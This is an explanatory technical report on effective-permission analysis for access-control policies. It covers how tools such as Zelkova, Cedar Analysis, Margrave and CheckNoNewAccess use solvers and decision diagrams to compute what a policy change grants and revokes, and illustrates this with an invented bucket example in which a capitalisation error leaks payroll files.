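# Effective-permission analysis: previewing what an access-control change grants and revokes

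## Why the text of a policy does not show who gains access

Access control decides who may do what to which data or service in a computer system. For a small system, an administrator can write these decisions as a matrix, with a row for each user, a column for each file and the permitted operations in the cells. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes how the matrix becomes too cumbersome as the organisation grows, so administrators instead write rules that carry the same information in far fewer words. A set of such rules is an access-control policy. A policy has no cells to look up, so finding out whether a given person may read a given file means working through the rules.

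Effective-permission analysis computes the access that results from a policy's rules. It is most useful when somebody proposes to change a policy. The person approving the change usually sees the old text beside the new, while an analysis tool shows what access people would gain and lose. The cloud providers Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud both offer such tools, which might also help approvers review changes written by AI agents.

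### Requests, statements and two rules

The basic unit is the request, a single attempt to do something. AWS's *Processing the request context* describes a request by four elements. The principal is the user, program, or role making the request. A role is an identity that a user or program takes on to work with a particular set of permissions. The action is the operation, such as reading or deleting, and the resource is the thing acted on. The conditions are the circumstances, such as the network address, the time of day, or a label attached to the principal.

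A policy consists of statements. Each statement has an effect, allow or deny, and a pattern for the four elements, and it matches a request only if every element fits. An example policy from AWS allows a principal to create one particular storage bucket (a named container for files) if the principal has the department label "123". A request to delete that bucket does not match, and neither does a request to create it from a principal with the label "321" or no department label.

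Two rules turn matches into a decision:

- **Default denial.** If no allow statement matches a request, the request fails.
- **An explicit deny wins.** If any deny statement matches a request, the request fails, however many allow statements match it as well.

AWS (2025) lists one exception to default denial, the root user who owns the whole account. Cedar, an open-source language for writing authorisation policies, also denies by default and lets an explicit deny win, but it uses the terms "permit" and "forbid". These two rules are common but not universal. XACML, an older standard language that Fisler and colleagues analysed, lets an author decide that a permit beats a deny, or that the earliest applicable rule decides the outcome. The order of the rules matters in the latter case, but not where an explicit deny wins.

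Implicit and explicit denies look the same to whoever made the request, but they behave differently when the policy changes. In an example from AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies*, one statement allows every account-administration action whose name begins with "Get" or "List", and another denies every such action whose name ends in "Report". Creating a policy is implicitly denied because no statement allows it, so adding an allow statement would permit it. Generating a credential report is explicitly denied, and adding an allow statement would not permit it because the deny would still match.

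The effective permissions are the set of requests that succeed once all this has been worked out. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, put it formally. A policy *p* is a function that returns true or false for each request *r*, and its meaning is the set of requests for which it returns true:

γ(*p*) = { *r* | *p*(*r*) = true }

Under the two rules above, γ(*p*) is the set of requests that match at least one allow statement and no deny statement. A policy change grants the requests that are in the new set but not the old one, and revokes those that are in the old set but not the new one.

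### The "reports" bucket

The following invented example shows the arithmetic in a simplified language where a single policy decides everything. In a real AWS account, six kinds of policy can affect one request, and the report covers the resulting complications later.

A company keeps files in a bucket named "reports". Its employees work in account 111, and one role in that account, PayrollAdmin, handles salaries. Two statements govern reading:

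```
S1  allow  account 111                    read  *
S2  deny   everyone except PayrollAdmin   read  payroll/*
```

The asterisk stands for any run of characters. The company now hires a contractor, who works in account 222 and needs the third-quarter figures. Somebody edits the policy:

```
S1  allow  account 111                    read  *
S2  deny   everyone except PayrollAdmin   read  Payroll/*
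S3  allow  account 222                    read  q3*
```

S3 is new. In S2, a lowercase "p" has become a capital, perhaps because the author was tidying up and thought folder names should start with a capital letter.

The capital matters because storage systems commonly treat names as exact strings. AWS's *Naming Amazon S3 objects* states that names in Amazon's storage service are case-sensitive, so "Apple/" and "apple/" are different prefixes. A bucket is a flat list of names, and the web console uses the slashes in those names to display folders. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* explains that the slash has no special role in matching, so an asterisk can match text that contains slashes. The invented bucket works the same way. The pattern `payroll/*` covers `payroll/june.csv` and `payroll/2026/june.csv`, but not `payroll-old.csv`. The pattern `q3*` covers `q3-revenue.csv` and `q3/board/minutes.pdf`,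 and it would also cover a salary file named `q3-salaries.csv`.

Under the old policy, S1 is the only allow statement, so nobody outside account 111 can read anything. Inside the account, S2 denies everyone except PayrollAdmin access to files whose names begin with `payroll/`. Under the new policy, S1 still allows account 111 access to everything, S3 allows account 222 access to the q3 files, and S2 denies access to files whose names begin with `Payroll/`. No such files exist, because the payroll files all have lowercase names, so no deny statement matches them now.

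| Who asks to read | `payroll/…` | `Payroll/…` (no files) | `q3…` | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PayrollAdmin | allowed, no change | allowed, no change | allowed, no change | allowed, no change |
| Rest of account 111 | **denied → allowed** | **allowed → denied** | allowed, no change | allowed, no change |
| Account 222 (contractor) | denied, no change | denied, no change | **denied → allowed** | denied, no change |
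| Anyone else | denied, no change | denied, no change | denied, no change | denied, no change |

The edit changes access in three ways. The contractor gains access to the q3 files, as intended. Everyone in account 111 except PayrollAdmin, which already had access, gains access to the payroll files, which was surely unintended. The same people lose access to names beginning with `Payroll/`. This has no effect today because no such file exists, but they would be unable to read one uploaded later.

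### Text difference and access difference

A text comparison of the two policies shows one added line and one altered character. A careful approver will spend their time on the added line because it names an outside account, asking who account 222 is, whether they need these files, and whether `q3*` is too broad. That line makes only a small change, which the company wanted. The altered character is a capital letter that looks like tidying, but it gives the whole staff access to everyone's salary.

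Ordinary testing would probably miss the mistake. The policy's author would check that the contractor can open `q3-revenue.csv` and that PayrollAdmin can still open `payroll/june.csv`, and both checks would pass. Nobody would try the request that went wrong, because nobody expected it to succeed, and people who gain access by accident get no error message to complain about. Fisler and colleagues describe the same problem when a policy is being repaired. A company finds sensitive information on a public web page, the administrator quickly modifies the policy, and reloading the page confirms that the information is gone. The reload tests only one request, so nobody knows what else the change altered.

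Conversely, a policy's text can change a great deal while the access it grants hardly changes. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application with a single statement that lets people view and comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file and not private. For readability, a developer splits this into three shorter statements, which permit owners, permit PNG and JPEG files, and forbid access to anything private. Each statement seems faithful to the original, but together they lock owners out of their own private photos, because the forbid statement applies to everybody and overrides any permit. The comparison tool in the Cedar Analysis toolkit reports the new version as "less permissive" for both viewing and commenting. When the developer drops the forbid statement and adds the privacy exception to the image statement alone, the tool reports that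 the policy is equivalent to the original, even though almost all of the text is different.

The length of an edit is thus a poor guide to its effect, and whether it appears to grant or revoke access is not much better. Deleting a deny statement can grant access, and adding an allow statement can grant none, as with the credential report. Fisler and colleagues do not treat gains of access as more worrying than losses, because some changes are meant to publish information, and an unexpected loss should then alarm whoever made the change. They conclude that users "will care not only about what changed but also how".

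### Why statements cannot be reviewed one at a time

An approver who checks that each statement is sensible can still misjudge the policy, because statements overlap. Backes and colleagues at AWS say that checking policies is "not compositional", meaning that correct parts do not guarantee a correct whole. Their example has two allow statements, one for requests from either of two private networks, vpc-a and vpc-b, and one for requests from an organisation, o-2. A third statement denies everything from vpc-b unless it comes from another organisation, o-1. A request from o-2 over vpc-b matches both allow statements, but the third statement denies it.

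A reviewer can interpret a deny statement on its own because no other statement can override it. Cedar's designers give this as a reason for the rule that a forbid wins: readers can understand a forbid statement independently of any permit statements "created now or in the future", and it works as a guardrail. Cedar skips any statement whose evaluation produces an error, however, so the guardrail holds only if the forbid statement evaluates without one. An allow statement read alone shows only an upper limit, the access it would grant if no deny statement interfered.

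For reviewing a *change*, though, the independence of deny statements helps less than it seems to. Read alone, the edited S2 is clear, true and harmless: it restricts reading names beginning with `Payroll/` to PayrollAdmin. But it no longer denies some requests that it used to deny, and whether that matters depends on which allow statements cover those requests. Here S1 covers them, so staff can now read the payroll files. Nobody edited S1, so a text comparison would show it as unchanged context or omit it.

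The effect of the same one-letter edit depends on the other statements. If S1 had covered only names beginning with `handbook`, the edit would have exposed nothing, because default denial would have kept the payroll files closed. If S3 had allowed the contractor to read everything, the original S2 would still have kept that outside company from reading the salaries, but the edited S2 would not. The edit could also expose the payroll files later. If it is approved and a colleague then widens S3 from `q3*` to `*`, believing that payroll has its own protection, the contractor would gain access to the payroll files without any further change to S2.

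A patient person can do this by hand for three short statements, as the table above shows. Backes and colleagues drew 1,387 policies at random from a collection in actual use and set aside those whose access was simple to summarise. The remaining 165, roughly one in eight, had a median length of 91 lines, and the longest had 810. So most policies may well be easy enough to read. For the rest, a reviewer would have to compare every allow statement with every deny statement that might overlap with it, taking into account the wildcards, exceptions and conditions in each, then do the same for the previous version and compare the two results.

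### Three questions that tools answer

The existing tools divide this labour among themselves, and they differ in the question they put to a policy.

Some tools analyze what a policy change could allow by considering every possible request, whether or not anyone has ever made it. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes a check that compares an edited policy with a reference policy, such as its existing version, and determines whether the edit grants new access. The check translates both policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, without using access logs. For the "reports" bucket, this kind of analysis has to include the payroll files, even if no employee has ever tried to open one.

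Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* evaluates the access attempts of the last 90 days under both the current and the proposed policy, and lists those whose outcome differs. The list is closer to people's daily work, since it contains only requests that somebody made. It would include the payroll files only if an employee without the PayrollAdmin role had tried to read one in that period.

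A policy simulator takes a principal, an action and a resource, and reports whether that request would be allowed. The tool described in AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* does this for each combination without sending a real request, and for an allow or an explicit deny it also shows which policy produced the result. For an ordinary employee's request to read `payroll/june.csv`, a simulator for the invented language would return "denied" under the old policy and "allowed", by S1, under the new one. The user would see this change only if they thought to test that request.

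## Translating a policy into a formula that a solver can check

Zelkova, AWS's policy analyser, covers every possible request by translating the policy into a logical formula and passing it to a solver. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which later tools inside and outside Amazon follow closely.

### From statements to a formula

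The formula has variables for the parts of a request: *p* for the principal, *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, and further variables for the conditions. A statement becomes a formula that is true for exactly the requests it matches. A policy then combines its allow statements A₁, A₂, … and its deny statements D₁, D₂, …, where ∧ stands for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

```
statement = (p is a listed principal) ∧ (a is a listed action)
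            ∧ (r is a listed resource) ∧ (every condition holds)

policy    = (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)
```

In the last line, the left half expresses default denial and the right half expresses the rule that an explicit deny wins.

We can write the "reports" policy in this form if we assume that a principal's full name begins with its account number, as in `111/PayrollAdmin`. S2′ is the edited version of S2, with the capital letter.

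```
S1    "111/" prefixOf p ∧ a = "read"
S2    p ≠ "111/PayrollAdmin" ∧ a = "read" ∧ "payroll/" prefixOf r
S2′   p ≠ "111/PayrollAdmin" ∧ a = "read" ∧ "Payroll/" prefixOf r
S3    "222/" prefixOf p ∧ a = "read" ∧ "q3" prefixOf r

old = S1 ∧ ¬S2
new = (S1 ∨ S3) ∧ ¬S2′
```

S1 puts no constraint on *r*, because its pattern, a lone asterisk, matches every name.

A request may lack the information that a condition refers to. Zelkova therefore gives each condition two variables, one for the value and one for whether the request includes it. An ordinary condition holds only if the value is present and passes the check. AWS also has operators that check the value only if it is present, and Zelkova encodes these as the implication "if the value is present, then it passes the check." An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a request without the value satisfies the condition.

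### What the solver does with it

Suppose the company wants to know whether anyone other than PayrollAdmin can read a payroll file. That question is also a formula:

```
Q = p ≠ "111/PayrollAdmin" ∧ a = "read" ∧ "payroll/" prefixOf r
```

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver receives the policy and the question joined by ∧. It either finds values for *p*, *a* and *r* that make the formula true or shows that none exist. Roughly, it treats each comparison as true or false and looks for a combination of truth values that satisfies the ands, ors and nots. Specialised procedures for strings, numbers and bits then check whether any values of *p*, *a* and *r* fit that combination.

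With the old policy, the solver immediately finds that no request satisfies both the policy and Q, because Q is the same formula as S2 and the policy requires ¬S2. With the new policy, the solver can make S1 true by choosing a principal whose name begins with `111/`. Q requires this principal to be somebody other than PayrollAdmin and the file name to begin with `payroll/`. S2′ matches such a principal only if the file name begins with `Payroll/`. No string begins with both prefixes, so S2′ cannot match, and the solver returns a solution such as `111/x` reading `payroll/`.

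The solver has no list of the company's employees or files. It considers every string that could be a name, so its solution may involve a person or file that does not exist.

Zelkova's users write their questions as policies rather than formulas. Backes and colleagues give the example of a university that wants files in one department's storage to be read only from the university's own network. The administrator writes a boundary policy that allows reading from that network and allows every other action from anywhere. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy allows any request that the boundary policy does not. The same check can compare two versions of one policy. In 2018 Zelkova returned only the verdict, and the paper listed showing users a concrete request as future work.

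### Wildcards, letter case and network addresses

Most of the work is in translating string patterns. Zelkova turns a pattern with one or two asterisks into simple tests on how a string begins, how it ends and what it contains. For `cs2*/*Exam`, it tests that the string begins with `cs2`, contains `/` and ends with `Exam`. The encoding needs an extra constraint when parts of the pattern can overlap in a string. For example, `abc` begins with `ab` and ends with `bc` but does not match `ab*bc`, so the encoding explicitly excludes it.

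These tests cannot express order. For `a*b*c*d`, they would require a `b` and a `c` somewhere in the string but not require the `b` to come first. Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more general notation for string patterns, when a pattern has more than two asterisks or contains `?`, which matches exactly one character. It also needs them when a policy compares the same value both case-sensitively and case-insensitively. Converting everything to lower case would break the case-sensitive comparison, so Zelkova expands the case-insensitive one into a pattern that lists both forms of each letter, as in `[pP][aA][yY]`.

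Zelkova represents network addresses as 32-bit numbers. The range 11.22.33.0/24 covers all addresses that share its first 24 bits. Zelkova encodes the test for whether an address is in this range by setting the address's last eight bits to zero and comparing the result with 11.22.33.0. For 11.22.0.0/16, it sets the last sixteen bits to zero and compares the result with 11.22.0.0. A solver can then prove that every address in the first range is also in the second, so a condition with the first range allows no more than the same condition with the second.

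### A hard problem that is usually quick

Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Each pattern works like a small machine that reads a name one character at a time and moves between a few states. To find a name that fits some patterns and avoids others, a solver may have to follow all the machines together, and ten machines with ten states each have up to ten billion joint states.

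Real policies seldom come near this. Backes and colleagues timed Zelkova on one million questions randomly selected from its actual use. It answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy and write out the result.

The rest can be much slower, and which questions are slow depends on the solver. Zelkova runs three side by side and takes whichever answer comes first. Z3 and CVC4 are general-purpose solvers built for a broader class of string problems, and a small change in the formula can turn a question they answer quickly into one they never finish. Neither could determine whether some string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. (None does, because the first asterisk of the second pattern can absorb the extra `b`.) Amazon's own extension, Z3Automata, handles only regular expressions, by building the machines described above. The paper counts how often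 each solver was the fastest, for one million questions that had a solution and one million that had none:

| Fastest solver | No request satisfies the formula | Some request does |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 965,092 | 959,543 |
| CVC4 | 34,908 | 39,932 |
| Z3Automata | 0 | 525 |

The 525 wins look negligible, but they often came on questions where the other two would have run forever.

The table leaves out any question that all three solvers failed to answer. Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it cannot translate, and the paper does not report how often this happens. The service that called Zelkova must then decide how to treat "unknown". To avoid missing any access, it must treat the result as a possible grant, which will sometimes raise a false alarm. Showing "unknown" as "no new access" would leave an approver worse off than having no tool.

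In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) puts the figure at a billion. Few of these calls come from a person checking a policy. Amazon's console uses Zelkova to label storage buckets as public or not public, a monitoring service calls it whenever a customer changes a relevant policy, and Amazon's security team periodically uses it to scan all the company's internal accounts. The volume shows that the method runs reliably at scale, but it does not measure how useful people find the answers.

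All of these figures come from Amazon employees writing about Amazon's own tool. The most detailed outside measurement comes from Stedi, a software company that built its own analyser on Z3 using most of Zelkova's encoding. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, timed it on 1,000 randomly generated policies. The median check took 58 milliseconds and 90% took less than 265, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds, and they had seen other cases take a minute or more. These timings exclude the time spent reading the policy, and the tool ignores conditions. It also treats every wildcard as a regular expression, which they think is one reason it is slow. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Stedi tested artificial policies and Amazon tested real ones, but Stedi's suggest that much of Zelkova's speed comes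 from careful encoding.

### Cedar, a language built to be analysed

Zelkova had to accept Amazon's policy language as it was. Torlak describes its encoding as sound but not complete, meaning that it misses no access that the policies allow but may report violations that are not real.

Cedar's designers chose the language's features to make analysis sound, complete and decidable (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). Decidable means that a method exists that always ends in a yes or a no. Cedar has no general loops, an author may multiply an integer only by a constant, and a wildcard comparison must use a fixed pattern. The translation into a formula also relies on a schema, which an application can supply to declare the types of principals and resources, the attributes of each type, and which actions apply to which types.

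In other respects Cedar is the richer language. For example, its groups can belong to other groups, which caused a problem that did not arise with Zelkova. A condition that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A can never hold, because Cedar forbids circular membership. Unless the formula includes that restriction, the solver will assume a circular membership and report that the condition can be true. The obvious fix is to add rules that no team is among its own ancestors and that a team inherits all the ancestors of any team it belongs to. But rules about *all* teams make the problem undecidable, and the solver may time out.

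Cutler and colleagues observed that a policy can refer to only a limited number of teams, users and resources, and that it is enough to state the rules for those. In the example, these are A and B. If A is in B, then A has all of B's ancestors. Because B is in A, A is one of B's ancestors, so A must be its own ancestor, which the other rule forbids. The solver correctly concludes that the condition can never hold. On the policies of three example applications, encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

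Decidability guarantees that some method will reach an answer, but it does not limit how long this takes. The regular-expression problems that Z3 and CVC4 failed to solve, for example, were decidable.

### SymCert and the proof behind the analysis

In 2024 the argument that Cedar's analysis is sound and complete was a proof on paper. Torlak, who works at AWS, has since turned it into one that a computer checks, using Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker. Her framework, SymCert, has four components:

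- The symbolic compiler translates each Cedar statement into a formula, with a special value for statements that produce an error.
- The symbolic authoriser combines these formulas so that the result is true when at least one permit applies and no forbid does.
- The hierarchy enforcer adds the membership rules for the teams, users and resources that the policy can refer to.
- The counterexample extractor converts the solver's solution into a concrete request, together with the data about users and resources that the request needs.

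Proving that every violation the tool reports is real required a reliable way to turn a solver's solution into a sensible example, which the extractor provides. A solution assigns attributes and groups to every conceivable user and resource, and it can be nonsense for those the policy never mentions. In Torlak's example, a policy lets every user of a learning platform take introductory computer-science courses, and the solver is used to check whether the policy denies everything. It finds that the policy does not, but in its solution the course category "All" is a member of itself. The extractor keeps the solver's choices for everything the policy can refer to, removes all other memberships, and discards whatever the example does not need. The resulting example has a user, Alice, who may take a course called "Lean 101".

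Torlak's first attempt at a proof, in a different system, was about 8,000 lines long, covered only part of the language, and was hard to maintain. The Lean version proves two simpler facts. First, when the compiler receives concrete values in place of variables, its result matches what Cedar would decide. Second, filling in the solver's values before compiling gives the same result as filling them in afterwards. The compiler's correctness then follows in four lines, because filling in the values after compiling must also give a result that matches Cedar's.

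An AWS service performs five analyses of Cedar policies. They check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy allows all that another does, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies never allow the same request. With SymCert in place, modelling all five analyses took less than an hour and proving them correct took seven more, which Torlak counts as one working day. This depended on about 660 hours of earlier work, including 505 on proofs. Extending SymCert to support each of three later additions to Cedar took at most eight days.

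Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. The typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, but each application has only two to fifteen policies, so these times are weak evidence of speed on large collections. The tool found possible authoring mistakes in three of the eight applications, where statements were redundant or had no effect because another statement already covered the same requests. This is a little surprising in examples written to teach the language.

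The proof assumes that the solver is correct. Anyone can catch a false report of a violation by submitting the extracted request to Cedar and checking whether it succeeds, but a false report that no violation exists comes with no request to test.

The proof also assumes that the application's data fit the schema and that every user or resource mentioned has a record. Cedar skips a statement that produces an error. Suppose a forbid statement blocks access to photos marked private, and the application fails to supply the record for one of these photos. Looking up the mark causes an error, so Cedar skips the forbid, and a permit that does not need the record may let the request through. Under its assumptions, the analysis would have correctly ruled this access out.

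Finally, the proof covers the Lean code, but AWS's production service runs a version that developers rewrote in Rust. Every day they feed both versions random inputs and compare the results. This is a strong test, and the same technique had found nearly two dozen bugs in Cedar by 2024, but it cannot prove that the two versions always agree. When AWS released the Lean version as open source in 2025, it wrote that the proof ensures that analysis results "exactly match" a policy's behaviour in production, which is true only if all these assumptions hold.

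### Whether anyone needs the guarantee

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 talk at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec, came out of an attempt to build a simplified Zelkova from the published paper. The talk recommends tools like Zelkova, but its abstract describes their main selling point, formal guarantees, as "likely unnecessary for the problem space" and adds that a verification is only as strong as the specification.

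Most policies are short, and a short one needs few tests. In the "reports" example, sixteen requests, one for each cell of the earlier table, cover every case for reading. The hard part is choosing them, because somebody has to notice that `payroll/` and `Payroll/` are different cases, and anyone who notices that has already found the mistake. The number of cases also multiplies with every condition, and Backes and colleagues report that customers who tried to list all possible requests soon found it intractable.

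The paper gives an example of an error that testing can miss. A course folder holds an exam and its answers. Students should be able to read only the exam, and teaching assistants should be able to read both files. Someone writes a policy that allows everyone to read the whole folder but denies students the answers. A careful author would test that students can open the exam but not the answers, and that assistants can open both. These tests all pass, but anyone in the world who is not a student can read the answers, because the policy allows everyone and denies only students.

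A pattern check, which searches the policy's text for known warning signs, would probably catch that one, since a wildcard in place of the principal is the best-known sign. It would have more trouble with the paper's other example, in which two policies let anyone send messages to a queue if the messages come from a particular source. The policies differ in one operator. The first requires the source to be present and correct, while the second checks the source only if the request names one, so a stranger who leaves it out can send messages freely. Zelkova marks the first as closed and the second as open to the world, although both have a wildcard and a condition that appears to restrict it. A pattern check could also search for the second policy's operator, but only after someone learned that it was dangerous.

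The argument against formal guarantees is weak as a case for replacing exhaustive search with tests and patterns, but stronger as a case against proving the search tool itself correct. Zelkova has no such proof and is still useful. SymCert's proofs caught subtle bugs in the compiler during development, but nobody has measured how often an unproved tool misleads its users. People outside Amazon have mostly been content with the search alone. At the same conference, Jones, a consultant at the security firm WithSecure, helped to present IAMSpy, which uses a solver to determine whether an identity can perform an action on a resource. *CloudSec* (2023) describes a library that makes it easier to apply solvers to security policies. Its developers used it to analyse thousands of permission records on an API platform called Tapis.

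A solver can miss a mistake in a policy if the question it is given contains the same mistake. Suppose someone wrote `Payroll/` in both the policy and the question, but the salary files are stored under `payroll/`. The solver would correctly report that only PayrollAdmin can read names beginning with `Payroll/`, but all staff could still read the salaries.

Stedi's employees must not be able to reach customers' data, so the company checked which roles could both read and write any stored file. Its analyser labels a role "allowed" if it can do everything in the question, "prohibited" if it can do none of it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Jeon and colleagues expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones, but they found one inconclusive role, which could read every file and write none. They attributed the label to insufficient evidence, but the solver had determined both what the role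 could read and what it could write. A role with full read access was labelled inconclusive because the question combined reading with writing.

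## Comparing the old policy with the new one

Stedi had to decide which access it was worried about before it could query the solver. Someone reviewing a policy change can skip that step, because they can compare the new version with the old one and ask which requests one allows and the other denies.

### Two formulas and four verdicts

Let `old` and `new` stand for the formulas of the two versions, which a tool builds from the policy text as before. Two more formulas describe the change:

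```
gained = new ∧ ¬old
lost   = old ∧ ¬new
```

A request satisfies `gained` if it succeeds only after the change, and `lost` if it succeeded only before it. The solver looks for a solution to each formula, and the two answers give one of four verdicts on the new policy:

| Solution to `gained`? | Solution to `lost`? | The new policy is |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent |
| yes | no | more permissive |
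| no | yes | less permissive |
| yes | yes | incomparable |

"Incomparable" is a valid result, meaning that each version allows something the other does not. If the solver cannot decide one formula, the answer to the other is still useful. For example, if `gained` has no solution, nobody gains access, whatever the result for `lost`.

For the "reports" bucket, `old` is S1 ∧ ¬S2 and `new` is (S1 ∨ S3) ∧ ¬S2′. No principal belongs to both accounts, and no file name begins with two of the prefixes `payroll/`, `Payroll/` and `q3`, so most of the terms cancel:

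```
gained = (S1 ∧ S2) ∨ S3
lost   = S1 ∧ S2′
```

The three changes in the earlier table are S1 ∧ S2 (the payroll leak), S3 (the contractor's new access), and S1 ∧ S2′ (the staff's lost access to names beginning with `Payroll/`). Both formulas have solutions, so the policies are incomparable.

That verdict is already a warning. If the author had only added S3, the contractor would have gained access and nobody would have lost any, so the verdict would have been "more permissive". An approver who expected that would wonder who had lost access. The warning is partly luck, though, because deleting S2 would have let the whole staff read the salaries without anyone losing access. The verdict would then have been "more permissive", the same as for the edit the company wanted.

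An approver can do better by adding their expectation to the formula. Suppose they believe that only account 222 should gain access:

```
gained ∧ ¬("222/" prefixOf p)
```

For the edit with the capital letter, the solver returns a solution such as `111/x` reading `payroll/`. It also finds a solution if the edit deletes S2, but none if the edit only adds S3.

### Margrave and the teaching assistants

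Comparison of this kind predates Zelkova. Margrave, which Fisler and colleagues built for XACML policies, uses decision diagrams instead of an SMT solver. A decision diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a request, such as "is the role faculty?" or "is the action assign?". Following the answers from the top leads to a terminal holding the policy's decision. The diagram stores identical branches only once and skips any question whose answer makes no difference, which usually keeps it small.

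Margrave's diagrams have four possible decisions: permit, deny, not applicable (no rule covers the request), and excluded (the user has ruled out the combination, such as one person being both student and faculty). To compare two policies, Margrave follows both diagrams at once and records the old and new decisions as an ordered pair, such as "deny, then permit". The combined diagram has sixteen terminals, one for each possible pair.

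These pairs distinguish an explicit deny from a default deny, which `gained` and `lost` do not. In the "reports" bucket, the old S2 explicitly denied the contractor the payroll files, while the edited policy denies them only by default. The contractor cannot read the files under either version, so neither formula includes them. A diagram with a question for each prefix would record a move from "deny" to "not applicable". Without the explicit deny, a colleague who later widened S3 would expose the salaries.

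The main example in the paper is a university's grading policy. Students may receive external grades, which are the final ones, and faculty may assign and view both internal and external grades. Somebody then adds teaching assistants to the policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave compares the two versions and lists eight cases that change from "not applicable" to "permit". These cover every combination of action (assign or view), kind of grade (internal or external), and whether the assistant is also a student.

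Four of the eight cases involve external grades. Fisler and colleagues write that a vigilant user would notice this immediately, since adding teaching assistants should not have affected external grades. Nobody had to write a rule such as "students may not assign external grades" in advance, but the user still has to recognise that the result is wrong. After the policy author restricts teaching assistants to internal grades, the comparison lists only cases involving assistants and internal grades.

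A later edit in the same example, which lets members of faculty families take courses and receive grades, is harder to judge. The comparison shows that every change concerns receiving grades, as intended, but some involve people who are also faculty. A professor married to another professor could now both assign and receive final grades. Fisler and colleagues say only that the output would "hopefully" lead the maintainer to think of such couples.

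They conclude that closely reading the differences uncovers most of the errors that checks against written rules find. The readers had constructed the example themselves, so this shows that the information is in the output but not that an ordinary administrator would find it.

The comparisons also start from the third version of the policy, after checks against written rules had exposed faults in the first two. In the first version, a student could make a permitted request to receive a grade and include in it an attempt to assign one. A comparison cannot reveal a fault like this if both versions contain it.

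Margrave was fast even on 2005 hardware. Fisler and colleagues tried it on the policy of Continue, a web application for submitting and reviewing conference papers. The policy needed 50 yes-or-no variables. Translating it into a diagram took about 2 seconds, and computing the difference between two versions then took 2 milliseconds.

Size could still be a problem, because a diagram can in the worst case grow exponentially with the number of variables. A security employee at a large American financial institution told Fisler and colleagues that its policies had at most about 100 variables, but a published case study of a European bank appeared to need at least 432. Margrave also treats each value as a bare label, so unlike a solver with string procedures, it cannot detect that `payroll/june.csv` begins with `payroll/`.

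Margrave's output was much less polished than its computation. It printed each difference as a row of digits, such as `00101001 N->P`, beneath a numbered list of what each digit stood for. This row means that a teaching assistant who is not also a student may now assign external grades. Fisler and colleagues admit that the raw output "is not yet refined enough for end-users" and suggest removing redundant rows, grouping the rest by attribute, and tracing each change back to the policy text. Eight rows are manageable, but the difference diagram for Continue had 1,133 nodes.

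### Cedar Analysis and the locked-out owners

The toolkit that AWS released for Cedar in 2025 reports the four verdicts by name. Its command-line tool takes two sets of policies and a schema, and gives a separate verdict for each combination of principal type, action and resource type. Two sets may be equivalent for viewing photos but incomparable for deleting them, and the tool would show these verdicts in separate rows.

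The photo-sharing application described earlier shows how a verdict exposes a mistake in a rewrite. Let `owner` mean that the user owns the photo, `image` that its file name ends in .png or .jpg, and `private` that somebody has marked it private. The developer's original policy and first rewrite are then:

```
old = owner ∨ (image ∧ ¬private)
new = (owner ∨ image) ∧ ¬private
```

Anything that satisfies `new` is not private and is either the user's own photo or an image, and `old` allows both. So `gained` has no solution. The other formula simplifies to:

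```
lost = owner ∧ private
```

These are the owners' own private photos, so the verdict is "less permissive". The developer's second rewrite has the same formula as `old`, so it is "equivalent".

The verdict is enough here because the developer was reorganising the text and expected "equivalent", so any other result means something went wrong. The verdict is much less informative when a change is meant to alter access, since "more permissive" could be either the intended result or a serious leak.

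In the photo example, the output doesn't include owners or private photos, so the developer has to work out who lost access, which is easy with three short statements but harder with thirty. Torlak's counterexample extractor goes further and produces a concrete request whenever two policies differ. AWS presents the command-line tool as a demonstration and hopes that others will build more sophisticated ones.

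The tool also uses subtraction within a single set of policies to find statements that have no effect. If A and B are permit statements and A ∧ ¬B has no solution, B already allows everything A does, and the tool reports A as "shadowed". If F is a forbid statement and A ∧ ¬F has no solution, F blocks everything A allows.

### CheckNoNewAccess

AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* documents a narrower comparison that Amazon offers its customers under the same name. The user supplies the existing policy, the new policy, and the policy type. An identity policy grants permissions to users or roles, while a resource policy grants access to something such as a bucket. The check returns PASS if the new policy allows no new access and FAIL if it might.

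The check uses Zelkova to test only whether `gained` has a solution. It returns PASS if the new policy is equivalent to the old one or less permissive, and FAIL if it is more permissive or incomparable. If somebody made the photo-sharing mistake in an Amazon policy, the check would return PASS even though the owners had lost access to their photos.

The user can work around this by running the check again with the two policies swapped. If the swapped check fails, people may have lost access, so the two runs together distinguish the four verdicts. This costs twice as much because Amazon charges for each check.

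The word "might" is needed because Zelkova sometimes returns "unknown". AWS explains that the check deliberately fails in that case, so that a pass still gives a high degree of assurance. However, the response doesn't show this. In Amazon's sample, FAIL comes with an unqualified message that the modified permissions "grant new access compared to your existing policy".

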